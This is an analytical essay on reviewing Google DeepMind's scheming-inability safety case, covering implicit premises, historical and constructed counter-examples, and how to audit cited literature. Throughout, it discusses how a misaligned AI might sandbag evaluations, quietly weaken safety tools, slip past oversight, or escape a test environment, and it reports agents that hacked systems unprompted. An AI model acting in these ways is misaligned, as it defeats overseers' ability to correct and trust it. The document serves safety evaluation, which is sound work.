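Reviewers can find what is missing from a step by restating it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an inductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and DeepMind's step from its tests to a claim about stealth is a good place to look for a missing subclaim. DeepMind used proxy tasks, which stand in for a capability that nobody can test directly in deployment. The lower claims are that these tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires and that the model does worse on them than humans. The upper claim is that the model lacks top human-level stealth.

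This does not follow yet. The model might have underperformed because the testers set it up badly or because it held back on purpose. The model in use might also be more capable than the one tested, since it may have tools, stored notes and information about its surroundings. To close these gaps, a reviewer could add the premise that if a model does worse than humans on these tasks, no system the company builds around it will reach top human-level stealth. DeepMind's diagram has no such premise, and it looks doubtful once written out. The reviewers also complained that DeepMind's argument steps generally lack the side-claims that would justify them.

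Unexplained evidence is easier to spot, because in a diagram it connects straight to a claim. DeepMind uses the test materials themselves as evidence that the proxy tasks reflect real stealth. Somebody would have to explain what stealth in real sabotage involves and show that the tasks require it. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same gap in a published template for arguing that a model cannot enable cyberattacks, where evidence directly supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

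Sometimes the evidence is missing as well. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for its premise about human staff. The reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples in the paper, only the short paragraph about skilled humans. They call the premise an intuitive analogy.

The reviewers compared the diagram with the text and found several mismatches of scope. In the diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it is "almost certainly incapable" of doing so. The text is mostly about severe harm via scheming, but the top claim covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers came to understand that DeepMind had made the top claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Such differences can also result from careless drafting.

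The mismatch led the reviewers to another implicit theory, that ordinary checks catch every non-covert route to severe harm. This is a large assumption, because a model with a slightly wrong goal could do damage openly without the people watching recognising it. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either narrow the claim to scheming or add arguments about the other routes.

Two of their complaints about the top claim are less convincing. They object that "even if misaligned" is untestable, but an inability argument is attractive because nobody has to test whether the model is misaligned. They also object that the claim is about "model X" in "deployment Y", but a general theory should have blanks like these. The fault is in the instantiation, because DeepMind has evidence only about particular model versions and never says exactly what Y is. It calls the setting "internal deployment", which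 might mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, including the teams behind Android, Search and Google Cloud.

Defining a vague term can change what a theory claims. DeepMind's case does not define severe harm. In an earlier paper, the company described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they took one from a New York law and British government guidance: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, in a single incident.

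Their choice of definition affects the verdict on Theory 1. A bad software update can cost $1 billion without any stealth, while significant harm to humanity is much harder to cause by accident. A reviewer who defines a vague term therefore also decides which counter-examples count, and should check whether the theory also fails under the developer's likely meaning. DeepMind is still responsible for supplying the missing definition, because nobody can test a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe.

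### What the procedure can miss

At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to the doubts they had noted on first reading and found a few significant ones that they had not developed in their structured work. One was that the case treats scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. Another was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. They had also wondered whether the case was really an inability argument, given how much of it is about human oversight.

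An earlier paper, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), helps with that last question by distinguishing several kinds of argument. In a "harm inability" argument, the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. In a "harm control" argument, safeguards would prevent the harm, and the developer has tested them on the assumption that the model will try to get around them. In a "scheming inability" argument, the model cannot scheme, which makes its harmful behaviour easy to catch. DeepMind's case is closest to scheming inability. Harmful behaviour is caught only if somebody is looking for it, so an argument of this kind always needs a premise about oversight, even when the developer presents it as an argument about the model alone.

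Balesni and colleagues also state openly much of what DeepMind leaves implicit. Any argument from failed tests to inability, they write, makes four assumptions:

- The developer has thought of every capability that could lead to harm.
- The tests cover all of these capabilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model will do in deployment.
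- The testers have brought out something close to the model's best performance.

For scheming, they add a fifth assumption, that a model that cannot scheme is highly unlikely to cause the kind of harm in question. They immediately mention a possible exception, in which someone could train a model to carry out a harmful plan it could never have devised itself.

This fifth assumption serves the same purpose as Theory 1. The paper appeared six months before DeepMind's, and David Lindner is an author of both. A reviewer might save a good deal of work by first looking for an earlier version of the argument whose assumptions are stated more openly.

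### Other implicit theories in the case

The reviewers' findings point to several further theories on which DeepMind depends.

| Implicit theory | What it has to justify | An obvious doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks require the same stealth as real sabotage | Inferring a lack of stealth from low scores | The test scenarios differ greatly from real work on code or research |
| A model that fails a small set of tests lacks the ability | Inferring a lack of awareness from failed tests | Most of the awareness tests are variations on one task |
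| The whole deployed system can do no more than the bare model | Applying the test results to real use | Tools, memory and instructions may supply what the model lacks |
| Harm would come from one AI acting much like one employee | Comparing AI with staff | Many copies, each with limited permissions, might together have very wide access |
| The result also holds for the model's immediate successors | Relying on the case after the model has changed | DeepMind is trying to improve some of the relevant abilities |

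The gap between model and system is easy to overlook because people use the same name for both. To show it, the reviewers wrote their own description of a typical internal deployment with eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, a memory, a gateway to tools, safety monitors and a human reviewer. DeepMind's tests mainly examine one component, the language model. For example, a deployed system might keep notes between sessions and so build up knowledge of its surroundings that no single-session test would reveal.

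The theory about successors is unusual because it concerns models that did not exist when DeepMind ran the tests. According to the reviewers, DeepMind limits the case to immediate successors within four months, which requires a theory of how fast the two capabilities can grow. In most industries, a tested product stays roughly the same unless its engineers change it, and they can examine each change. An AI developer is always working on the next model and wants it to be better at planning, understanding what people think, and knowing its own situation, because customers find these abilities useful. The same abilities make scheming easier. The reviewers therefore ask for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would mean the case is no longer valid.

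In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind relies less on elapsed time and more on signs of change to decide when to reassess a model. It checks new versions for material increases in capability, using indicators such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also rerun light versions of its more specific tests. It requires a full new assessment only if the increase could materially undermine the earlier justification. This is more sensible than a fixed period, but if DeepMind relies on general benchmarks alone, its implicit theory is that stealth and situational awareness cannot improve much while those scores stay about the same.

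### Must the model lack one capability or both?

The reviewers object to the "or" in line 2 of the argument. They describe a model that has stealth but no situational awareness, and still causes severe harm because somebody put the relevant information into its instructions. They also describe a model with awareness but no stealth, which might manipulate employees into reducing oversight or do harm openly with the support of the people around it. They recommend replacing "or" with "and", so that DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both.

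This is mistaken as a correction to the logic, because if harm requires both capabilities, lacking either one prevents it. If the reviewers' examples work, they count against Theory 1 by showing that harm does not require both. (The reviewers attach both doubts to the claim that contains Theory 1, although they list the "or" as a fault in itself.) DeepMind could then adopt a weaker theory, that harm requires at least one of the capabilities. The table shows which models would pass under each theory.

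| The model has | Cleared if harm requires both capabilities | Cleared if harm requires at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth only | Yes | No |
| Awareness only | Yes | No |
| Both capabilities | No | No |

These examples may not work as counterexamples. A model that reads about its situation in its instructions, and can use what it reads, arguably has situational awareness. DeepMind's account of the term includes knowing such facts, using them, and seeking new ones, and the reviewers' model lacks at most the last of these. The other model manipulates employees without their noticing, which seems to require some stealth. A model that does harm openly needs no stealth, but it is not scheming, so that example refutes the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram but not the narrower claim in the text.

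The weaker theory also conflicts with other parts of the review. The reviewers invented three scenarios in which an employee gives a model too much freedom. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of important systems, a colleague approves the changes without seeing the risk, and Google Cloud fails under ordinary load. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful rather than necessary in all three scenarios. If that is right, a model that lacks both capabilities can still cause severe harm, so the broad claim is false even with "and" in place of "or".

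A better reason to ask for evidence of both is that it can increase confidence in the argument. The guidance the reviewers followed discourages "or" arguments because one sub-claim alone often gives too little assurance. Suppose DeepMind is 80 per cent confident that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, DeepMind can be 96 per cent confident that the model lacks at least one, but only 64 per cent confident that it lacks both. The "or" claim can therefore hold even if one judgement is wrong, provided DeepMind has evidence for both parts. The benefit shrinks if the same error could affect both sets of tests. A model that deliberately did badly could spoil all sixteen tests, and if the two judgements were always right or wrong together, DeepMind's confidence would stay at 80 per cent.

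The choice between "or" and "and" matters most for future models. Suppose a later Gemini can solve the stealth tests but not the awareness tests. With "or", DeepMind can still declare it safe based on the awareness tests alone. With "and", the safety case no longer holds once the model has either capability. That would be a reasonable safety margin for a developer that is not quite sure of Theory 1.

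### Can a reviewer make any argument valid?

The procedure starts from the disputed idea that one should restate an argument so that its conclusion follows from its premises. Scholars of argument call this natural language deductivism, a term critics coined as an insult because they thought the idea misrepresents how people reason informally. Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted the label "with pride". They argue that a safety case is not an ordinary informal argument, and that a gap in its reasoning may hide a safety flaw.

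One objection is that restating arguments this way makes validity worthless, because any argument becomes valid if somebody adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". For example, the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm because its name begins with G becomes valid with the added premise that no model whose name begins with G can cause severe harm. The restatement might even make a bad argument look rigorous.

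But everyone can now see and challenge the added premise, and nobody would accept the one about names. Bloomfield and Rushby separate validity from soundness, which also requires the premises to be true, and they leave soundness to human judgement. Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, make the separation stricter. They write a case in Agda, a programming language for proofs, as a theory containing the vocabulary and basic assumptions, plus a proof that uses them. A computer can then check the proof, but not whether default oversight stops human saboteurs.

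The reply is good, but it depends on how the reviewer words the premise. "If Gemini 2.5 Pro fails these sixteen tests, it cannot cause severe harm" only repeats the step, so a critic has little to examine. "No model that fails these tests can cause severe harm" also covers other models, so a critic can look for exceptions among them. But a general premise may be stronger than the developer needs, and the reviewer may then refute a theory that nobody holds. A fair reviewer would choose the weakest general premise that makes the step valid and ask the developer whether they intended it. DeepMind's reviewers had so little contact with the company that they could hardly do this for each step.

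Reviewers should also allow some leniency about the form of DeepMind's case. Bloomfield and Rushby note on their website that DeepMind organised its paper as a safety case without following any specific method. When the reviewers list missing side-claims and other breaches of their chosen notation, they are partly judging DeepMind by rules it never adopted. A missing side-claim is a serious finding only if the premise that belongs there is doubtful.

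Restating an argument deductively can also be unfair if the argument was only meant to make its conclusion probable. A single exception refutes the premise that every model that fails the tests lacks situational awareness, but not the premise that nearly all such models lack it. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this by asking only for premises that are "reasonable or plausible", so that the conclusion is reasonable or plausible too. Another solution is to state the uncertainty in the claims themselves. If at most one in a thousand models that fail these tests could cause severe harm, and nothing distinguishes Gemini from the others, then the probability that Gemini could do so is at most 0.1 per cent. DeepMind's "almost certainly incapable" seems to be a claim of this kind, but a reviewer could test it only if DeepMind gave a probability for "almost certainly" and explained where it came from.

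## How do counter-examples test a theory?

Once a reviewer has stated a theory, the most direct test is to look for a counter-example, a case in which the theory's conditions hold but its conclusion fails. A single misaligned AI that caused severe harm without top human-level stealth, or without basic situational awareness, would refute Theory 1.

DeepMind's supporting premise, that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm, is easier to refute. One employee who has caused severe harm under default oversight would be enough. That example would remove DeepMind's main reason for believing Theory 1, but it would not refute the theory itself, because an AI might still need great stealth even if some people do not.

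Bloomfield and colleagues, who compare defeaters to falsification in science, have terms for this difference. An exact defeater negates the claim it targets, while an exploratory defeater only casts doubt on it. "Some employee has caused severe harm under default oversight" is an exact defeater of the premise about staff, but only an exploratory defeater of Theory 1. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents its historical incidents as "direct rebutting counter-examples" to Theory 1, but this overstates what they show. Incidents caused by humans also can't test the part of Theory 1 about situational awareness, since employees know what they are and where they work.

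### A threshold for severe harm

Reviewers need a threshold for severe harm before they search for counter-examples. Without one, the developer can dismiss any incident as not severe enough, and a reviewer who wants a counter-example can keep lowering the standard until some incident meets it.

DeepMind's reviewers based their threshold on two sources. The first is New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, for which they cite Wikipedia. In their summary, the law defines catastrophic harm as the death or severe injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The second is a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which defines severe harm as billions of pounds of economic impact, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

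The reviewers took the financial threshold from the law and the thresholds for deaths and casualties from the British scale, without explaining why they combined the two. An accident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would meet the law's definition, as they describe it, but not their own.

DeepMind had earlier described only the two ends of the range of severity. A harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, is not severe, while a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity clearly is. The reviewers' threshold, a loss of $1 billion, lies between the two, so an incident that meets it may not be severe in DeepMind's sense.

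### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a routine software update, and Windows computers around the world began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a fault that had been in the software since February. The definition of a new feature listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests had always set the 21st field to accept anything, so the software never tried to read the missing input. The July 19 update was the first to require a specific value in that field, which made the software read memory beyond the end of the list and crash the computer.

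Several checks had missed the mismatch. A validation program compared the new file with the faulty definition and passed it. CrowdStrike then sent the file out without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines receives an update first. Microsoft's certification tests did not include the new file, because they cover each release of the software with the update files that exist at the time.

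Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The financial loss is harder to establish. The reviewers write of "an estimated $2 billion or more" in the UK alone. Their source, *CrowdStrike IT outage could cost UK economy up to £2.3bn* (Wells, 2024), reports a calculation by Kovrr, a company that models cyber risk. Kovrr's *The UK Cost of the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024) states that the cost "will likely fall between" £1.7 and £2.3 billion, or $2.18 to $2.96 billion. Kovrr derived this range from CrowdStrike's market share and an assumed 24 hours of downtime. The reviewers' wording fits the lower end, but the figure comes from a model, not a count of actual losses.

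A separate estimate makes it very likely that the outage meets the threshold. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance provider Parametrix, estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Even if that figure were five times too high, the losses would exceed $1 billion.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American trading firm whose software sent customers' orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), a code change in 2005 had broken a function that the firm had stopped using but never removed. In late July 2012, Knight deployed new code incorrectly, and on August 1 some orders triggered the old function. The software no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, it sent over four million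 orders to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight Capital does not meet the reviewers' definition of a counter-example, because the loss is less than half of their threshold, even though they call it one of their two "especially clear" cases. It is still useful evidence about oversight, because it shows how much an automated system can do before people react.

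### Société Générale, January 2008

The reviewers mention the French bank Société Générale only briefly, in an appendix, although it is their most relevant case. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the bank, secretly bet enormous sums on share prices. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, describes how the betting began in 2005 and grew massively from March 2007. Between January 2 and 18, 2008, he built a position of €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it sold the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profits from 2007.

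Kerviel concealed what he was doing by entering fictitious trades that made his risks appear to cancel out. The inspectors identified 947 of them. He favoured trades with a late start date, because nobody would ask the other party to confirm them for some time, and he cancelled them before anyone did. When colleagues asked questions, he lied, and on seven occasions he backed up his lies with forged emails. The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen money, but they thought he stood to gain a larger bonus.

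The reviewers list this case among those that did not involve "top-human covert behaviour". They give no argument for this, and the evidence is mixed. Dark Reading quotes the official conclusion that Kerviel's "skill in concealing his positions, risks, and earnings" allowed him to evade detection. But *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports that his trades triggered 93 alerts, which the bank's staff did not follow up properly. His desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, and the next manager never consulted the database of trades, which would have revealed the fraud. The bank also had some reason to stress Kerviel's skill, because doing so made its failure to catch him look less careless, though its inspectors criticise his managers at length.

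DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was among the most skilled humans, whom its paper exempts, but it would need evidence of his skill other than the size of the bank's loss. If success alone proved top-level stealth, no employee could ever count against the premise, and it would no longer be a claim about the world. Kerviel set off 93 alerts and talked his way past them, which shows that he was good at lying but not at avoiding notice.

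| | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital | Société Générale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probably several billion dollars | Over $460 million | €4.9 billion |
| Above $1 billion? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intent | Accident | Accident | Deliberate rule-breaking, probably for a bonus |
| Concealment | None | None | Extensive, for years |
| Likeness to an AI system | One accepted change reaches millions of machines | Software acts faster than its overseers | An insider pursues his own goal and deceives his overseers |

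### Do accidents count?

DeepMind's best defence is that its premise concerns deliberate sabotage, and that two of these incidents were accidents. Its text does refer to humans sabotaging or taking over the company. Oversight of staff includes measures that work mainly against bad intentions, such as background checks and the threat of prison, and a programming error does not test them. Bloomfield and colleagues would call this defence a second-level defeater, a doubt about a doubt. It meets their requirement that such a defeater do more than reassert the original claim.

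The defence does not work for the safety case's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Misaligned models can make honest mistakes too. If one wrote an update like CrowdStrike's and the company released it, the claim would be false whatever the model intended.

The accidents are also evidence about sabotage. CrowdStrike's checks would presumably have passed the same file if somebody had planted the flaw on purpose, because they examined the file and not its author's motives. The saboteur would then have had to keep quiet, which requires some stealth, but far less than the best human level.

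But a saboteur can't count on finding such a gap. Software companies accept huge numbers of changes, and CrowdStrike's flaw was one of the very few that passed every check and then crashed millions of computers. If a deliberately flawed change has a one in 1,000 chance of doing severe harm, someone who submits ten has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An AI that submits 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, if the attempts are independent and its overseers mistake the failures for ordinary bugs. The accidents are therefore better evidence about AI systems that write a lot of code than about human saboteurs.

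The Société Générale case does not depend on any of this, because the deception was deliberate. It refutes the premise in DeepMind's diagram, which has no exception for skilled people. Kerviel caused severe harm, as the reviewers define it, while working under the ordinary controls of a large bank. The bank's inspectors found that staff had mostly carried out those controls according to procedure. The case weakens the more limited premise in the text but does not refute it, since nobody has compared Kerviel's stealth with other people's. The broad version of Theory 1, which covers every kind of severe harm, fails if an AI with an engineer's access can make an engineer's mistakes. The version limited to scheming has not been refuted, but it has lost much of its support.

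These verdicts depend on the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. If it means significant harm to humanity, a loss that fell mainly on one bank does not qualify. Whether the CrowdStrike outage qualifies is debatable. It stopped card payments in supermarkets and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights, but according to Kovrr, 97 per cent of systems were working again after nine days. Under this stricter definition, the historical search has not produced a clear counter-example.

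### Constructed counter-examples

Reviewers can't find a direct counter-example to Theory 1 in history until a misaligned AI has caused severe harm. In the meantime, they can construct one by describing a realistic course of events in which the harm occurs even though the AI lacks one of the capabilities. A possible case is enough to refute a claim that something could not happen.

DeepMind's reviewers brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four of them. For each, they judged which capabilities the AI would need.

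| Route to harm | Must the AI be misaligned? | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gradually weakens the company's safety tools, and a later model takes advantage | Yes | Probably necessary | Generally not necessary |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand its work | No | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| The AI takes harmful action by itself | Yes | Less than DeepMind assumes | Less than DeepMind assumes |
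| An employee gives the AI too much access by mistake | Not in every scenario | Helpful | Helpful |

The reviewers think the AI needs little stealth to weaken safety tools on purpose, because people cannot check such a large volume of work. When it acts by itself, the surrounding software may make up for some of what it lacks, for example by linking many harmless-looking steps.

Both routes that need neither capability can lead to harm that the AI doesn't intend. Like the accidents, they count against the broad version of Theory 1. The reviewers think situational awareness is probably necessary for an AI to deliberately undermine safety tools, so they agree with DeepMind on that point. If Theory 1 is limited to scheming, their pathways mainly challenge the level of stealth required.

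These judgements come from discussions among six people, not from experiments. The reviewers rate over-reliance as "highly plausible" without robust oversight, employee mistakes as moderately plausible, and the gradual weakening of safety tools as having low to moderate plausibility, but they give no probabilities. At one point they also misstate DeepMind's requirement as "top-human level" situational awareness, when it is only basic awareness, which makes the gap between the theory and their pathways look wider than it is.

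An invented counter-example can also assume, without the reviewers noticing, the capability that the AI supposedly lacks. In one employee-mistake scenario, an agent leaves a badly isolated test environment and establishes itself outside the company's control. The reviewers list situational awareness as merely helpful here, but it is hard to see how an agent could do this without some idea of where it is. The scenario in which a coding agent's faulty settings bring down Google Cloud is more convincing, because the agent only has to make a mistake that a colleague overlooks. Reviewers should therefore write down what the AI has to know and hide at each step, and ask the developer whether the deployment would allow that step.

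### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents have since caused real incidents. In the best known, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), an OpenAI agent hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026 and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems. These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

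Four more incidents in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

As far as is publicly known, none of these incidents cost $1 billion, killed 100 people or injured thousands, so they are not counter-examples to Theory 1, whatever the agents' capabilities were. They do bear on the premise that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee staff. If an agent made no effort to hide and the company still took months to notice, the company's oversight was weak. If the agent did hide, the delay fits DeepMind's view that stealth matters, but it weakens the claim that current models have little stealth capability. A reviewer would need records of what each agent did to tell these explanations apart. The incidents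 also involve another company, so they do not show how DeepMind oversees Gemini.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This number indicates how widespread the behaviour was but does not measure the damage. It also points to a gap in the reviewers' definition, which counts only harm from a single incident. If the same fault in a model cost 100 organisations $20 million each, the definition does not settle whether the $2 billion total came from one incident or 100.

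### How a developer can repair a theory

A developer that accepts a counter-example has several options, and the reviewers suggest versions of most of them.

DeepMind could narrow its top claim to severe harm via scheming. This is honest and takes little work, and the CrowdStrike outage would no longer be a counter-example. But such accidents would still be possible, so somebody has to cover them in another safety case, and whoever approves the deployment must know that this one leaves them out. The Société Générale case would still be a counter-example because it involved deliberate deception.

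DeepMind could **add a side-claim** that states the oversight its argument requires. The reviewers suggest tying the claim to an environment with specific oversight mechanisms, so that the safety case no longer applies if the company fails to implement them. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for the type of file that had caused it. A comparable side-claim might be that no change written by the AI reaches more than 1 per cent of machines until engineers have watched it run for a day. If losses are proportional to the number of machines, this rule would have cut a $5.4 billion loss to $54 million. A reviewer can check whether a company follows such a rule much more easily than whether it has "default oversight". However, the safety case then depends on controls as well as on the model's inability, and DeepMind would need evidence that the controls work against an AI that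 is trying to get around them.

**DeepMind could lower the capability threshold** by saying that severe harm requires the stealth of an average employee instead of top human-level stealth. Theory 1 would then be harder to refute because fewer cases of harm would fall below the threshold, although harms that need no stealth would still be counter-examples at any threshold. The rest of the argument would be harder to support, since DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks even average stealth, and future models will pass the lower threshold sooner.

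DeepMind could drop the theory and argue from what the model can reach instead of what it can hide. If a model can only suggest text to a few researchers and has no access to other systems, there may be few ways for it to cause a billion-dollar loss, however stealthy it is. This argument would suit a small deployment much better than one across all of Google, and it would still have to address researchers who act on bad suggestions.

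A repair does little to improve a theory if it excludes only the case that prompted it. For example, a rule against update files with a missing 21st input would prevent a repeat of CrowdStrike's accident but leave nearly every similar accident possible. Reviewers should therefore also test the repaired theory against new cases.

### When a search finds nothing

If reviewers look for counter-examples and find none, the theory gains some support. The more likely the search was to find a counter-example if the theory were false, the stronger the support. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks the theory is as likely to be false as true. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false theory, finding no counter-example lowers the probability that the theory is false from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the probability falls to about 47 per cent.

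For Theory 1, a search of only historical cases is closer to the weaker kind. Companies have used capable AI agents for only a short time, and the record may omit successful covert harm by AI, just as it may omit successful human saboteurs. Constructed cases help fill the gap, but they depend on the imagination of the people who construct them.

The searchers' motives also matter. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so if they had found nothing, that would have been stronger evidence than the same result from a team that hoped to release it. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a systematic search for defeaters to hazard analysis, in which engineers work methodically through what could go wrong. Reviewers who find no counter-examples should also state which industries, periods and kinds of failure they covered, so that others can judge what they might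 have missed.

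## How does a reviewer check that cited literature supports a theory?

Developers often cite published work to support a theory, and a reviewer can check whether that work does support it. If it doesn't, the developer has not yet given a good reason to believe the theory. The theory may still be true, whereas a counter-example would refute it.

DeepMind's safety case is a good example for checking cited literature, because half of its Theory 1, the claim about situational awareness, depends on citations that DeepMind labels "expert consensus".

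The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished a warrant from its backing, the material that justifies it. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording biomedical claims and their evidence in a standard form, treats a warrant as a summary of its backing. If the summary distorts or fabricates the backing, the claim is in doubt. A literature audit compares the summary with each source it relies on.

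### How often are citations wrong?

Most of the research on citation accuracy comes from medicine. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that authors credit to a source. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong and that 8.0 per cent were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. One such claim was about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the cited sources never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

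These rates have not improved since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, reported a higher total, 25.4 per cent, because they divided the errors by the number of sources. This exaggerates the rate, since authors often cite one source several times. With the newer method, the older studies give 17.0 per cent. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5 per cent. In ecology, according to *MyCites*, a study of 306 citations found that 7.2 per cent had no support in the cited article. In 11.1 per cent, the article could be read differently, sometimes with the opposite meaning.

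If each citation had an 8 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others, a theory that cites five works would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one serious error. Error rates in AI safety cases may be quite different, and even the medical studies vary widely.

A literature can also mislead even when most of its citations are accurate. In 2009, Greenberg described how citation can give a claim unwarranted authority. Researchers neglect papers that weaken the claim, repeat it in papers that present no data on it, and turn a hypothesis into a fact "through citation alone". *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on removing tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. In 51 follow-up studies, researchers who believed in the operation mostly cited work that also supported it, and an article that questioned its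 effectiveness received only two citations.

### The steps of an audit

The procedure below is a reconstruction. Most of it comes from what DeepMind's reviewers did, and the fifth step comes from Greenberg's findings.

1. **Fix the exact premise** that the argument needs, including its scope and any threshold.
2. **Record what the developer cites each source for.** It may cite one work as support and another only as background.
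3. **Find the passage** that is supposed to do the work, after confirming that the source exists.
4. **Grade the passage.** It may support the premise, support only a weaker one, be irrelevant, or contradict the premise.
5. **Trace the passage to its original evidence.** If it cites another paper, read that paper too.
6. **Search for contrary work**, including contrary passages in the cited sources.
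7. **Restate the premise** in the strongest form that the sources support, and see what happens to the rest of the argument.

The first step matters because a reviewer who grades a whole sentence can't tell which part the cited source fails to support. According to *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a sentence with a citation may combine several propositions, including some that the source was never meant to support.

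In the fourth step, a reviewer can easily miss that a source supports only a weaker premise, because the source is on the right topic and its author seems to agree. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research methods. One team wrote that it had held three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". The cited study had only counted the focus groups in each of 220 papers, and the counts ranged from 1 to 96. The researchers who did the count later checked 205 articles that cited their study, and about half had turned its description into a recommendation.

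### Auditing the "expert consensus"

DeepMind needs the premise that every misaligned AI that causes severe harm has at least basic situational awareness. This premise contains three claims: that situational awareness is necessary, that the minimum level is "basic", and that this holds for every kind of severe harm from a misaligned AI. A source might support one of these claims but not the others.

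DeepMind cites Cotra (2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, for the premise. It cites three more works to show that researchers disagree about how much awareness, and what type, is needed for harm: Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), *Taken out of context*; Laine and colleagues (2024), *Me, Myself, and AI*; and Phuong and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The last column of the table gives the verdicts in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

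| Work | What DeepMind cites it for | What it contains | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Severe harm requires awareness | A hypothetical story in which a highly aware model takes over | Deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but the work sets no minimum |
| Ngo and colleagues | Severe harm requires awareness | A conceptual argument that awareness helps a model to exploit its training and hide its goals | It explains why awareness matters, but also describes failures without it |
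| Berglund and colleagues | Disagreement about level and type | Experiments on one ability that contributes to awareness | Mainly about measurement, with no danger threshold |
| Laine and colleagues | Disagreement about level and type | A dataset for measuring awareness in language models | Mainly about measurement, with no danger threshold |
| Phuong and colleagues (2024) | Disagreement about level and type | Tests of dangerous capabilities, including a model's reasoning about itself | The most relevant of these three, but only partial support for the threshold |

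In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for work that people rate highly. Alex learns how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong, so it behaves well whenever they might catch it misbehaving. Magma then deploys a huge number of copies, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and the copies seize control. Alex's awareness is far more than basic. Cotra compares it to that of a young lawyer who knows that drinking at work parties will affect their chance of becoming a partner.

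The story is an argument that high awareness, together with strong planning ability and careless training, would probably be *enough* for a takeover. DeepMind needs a source showing that awareness is *necessary*, and the story doesn't rule out a takeover without it.

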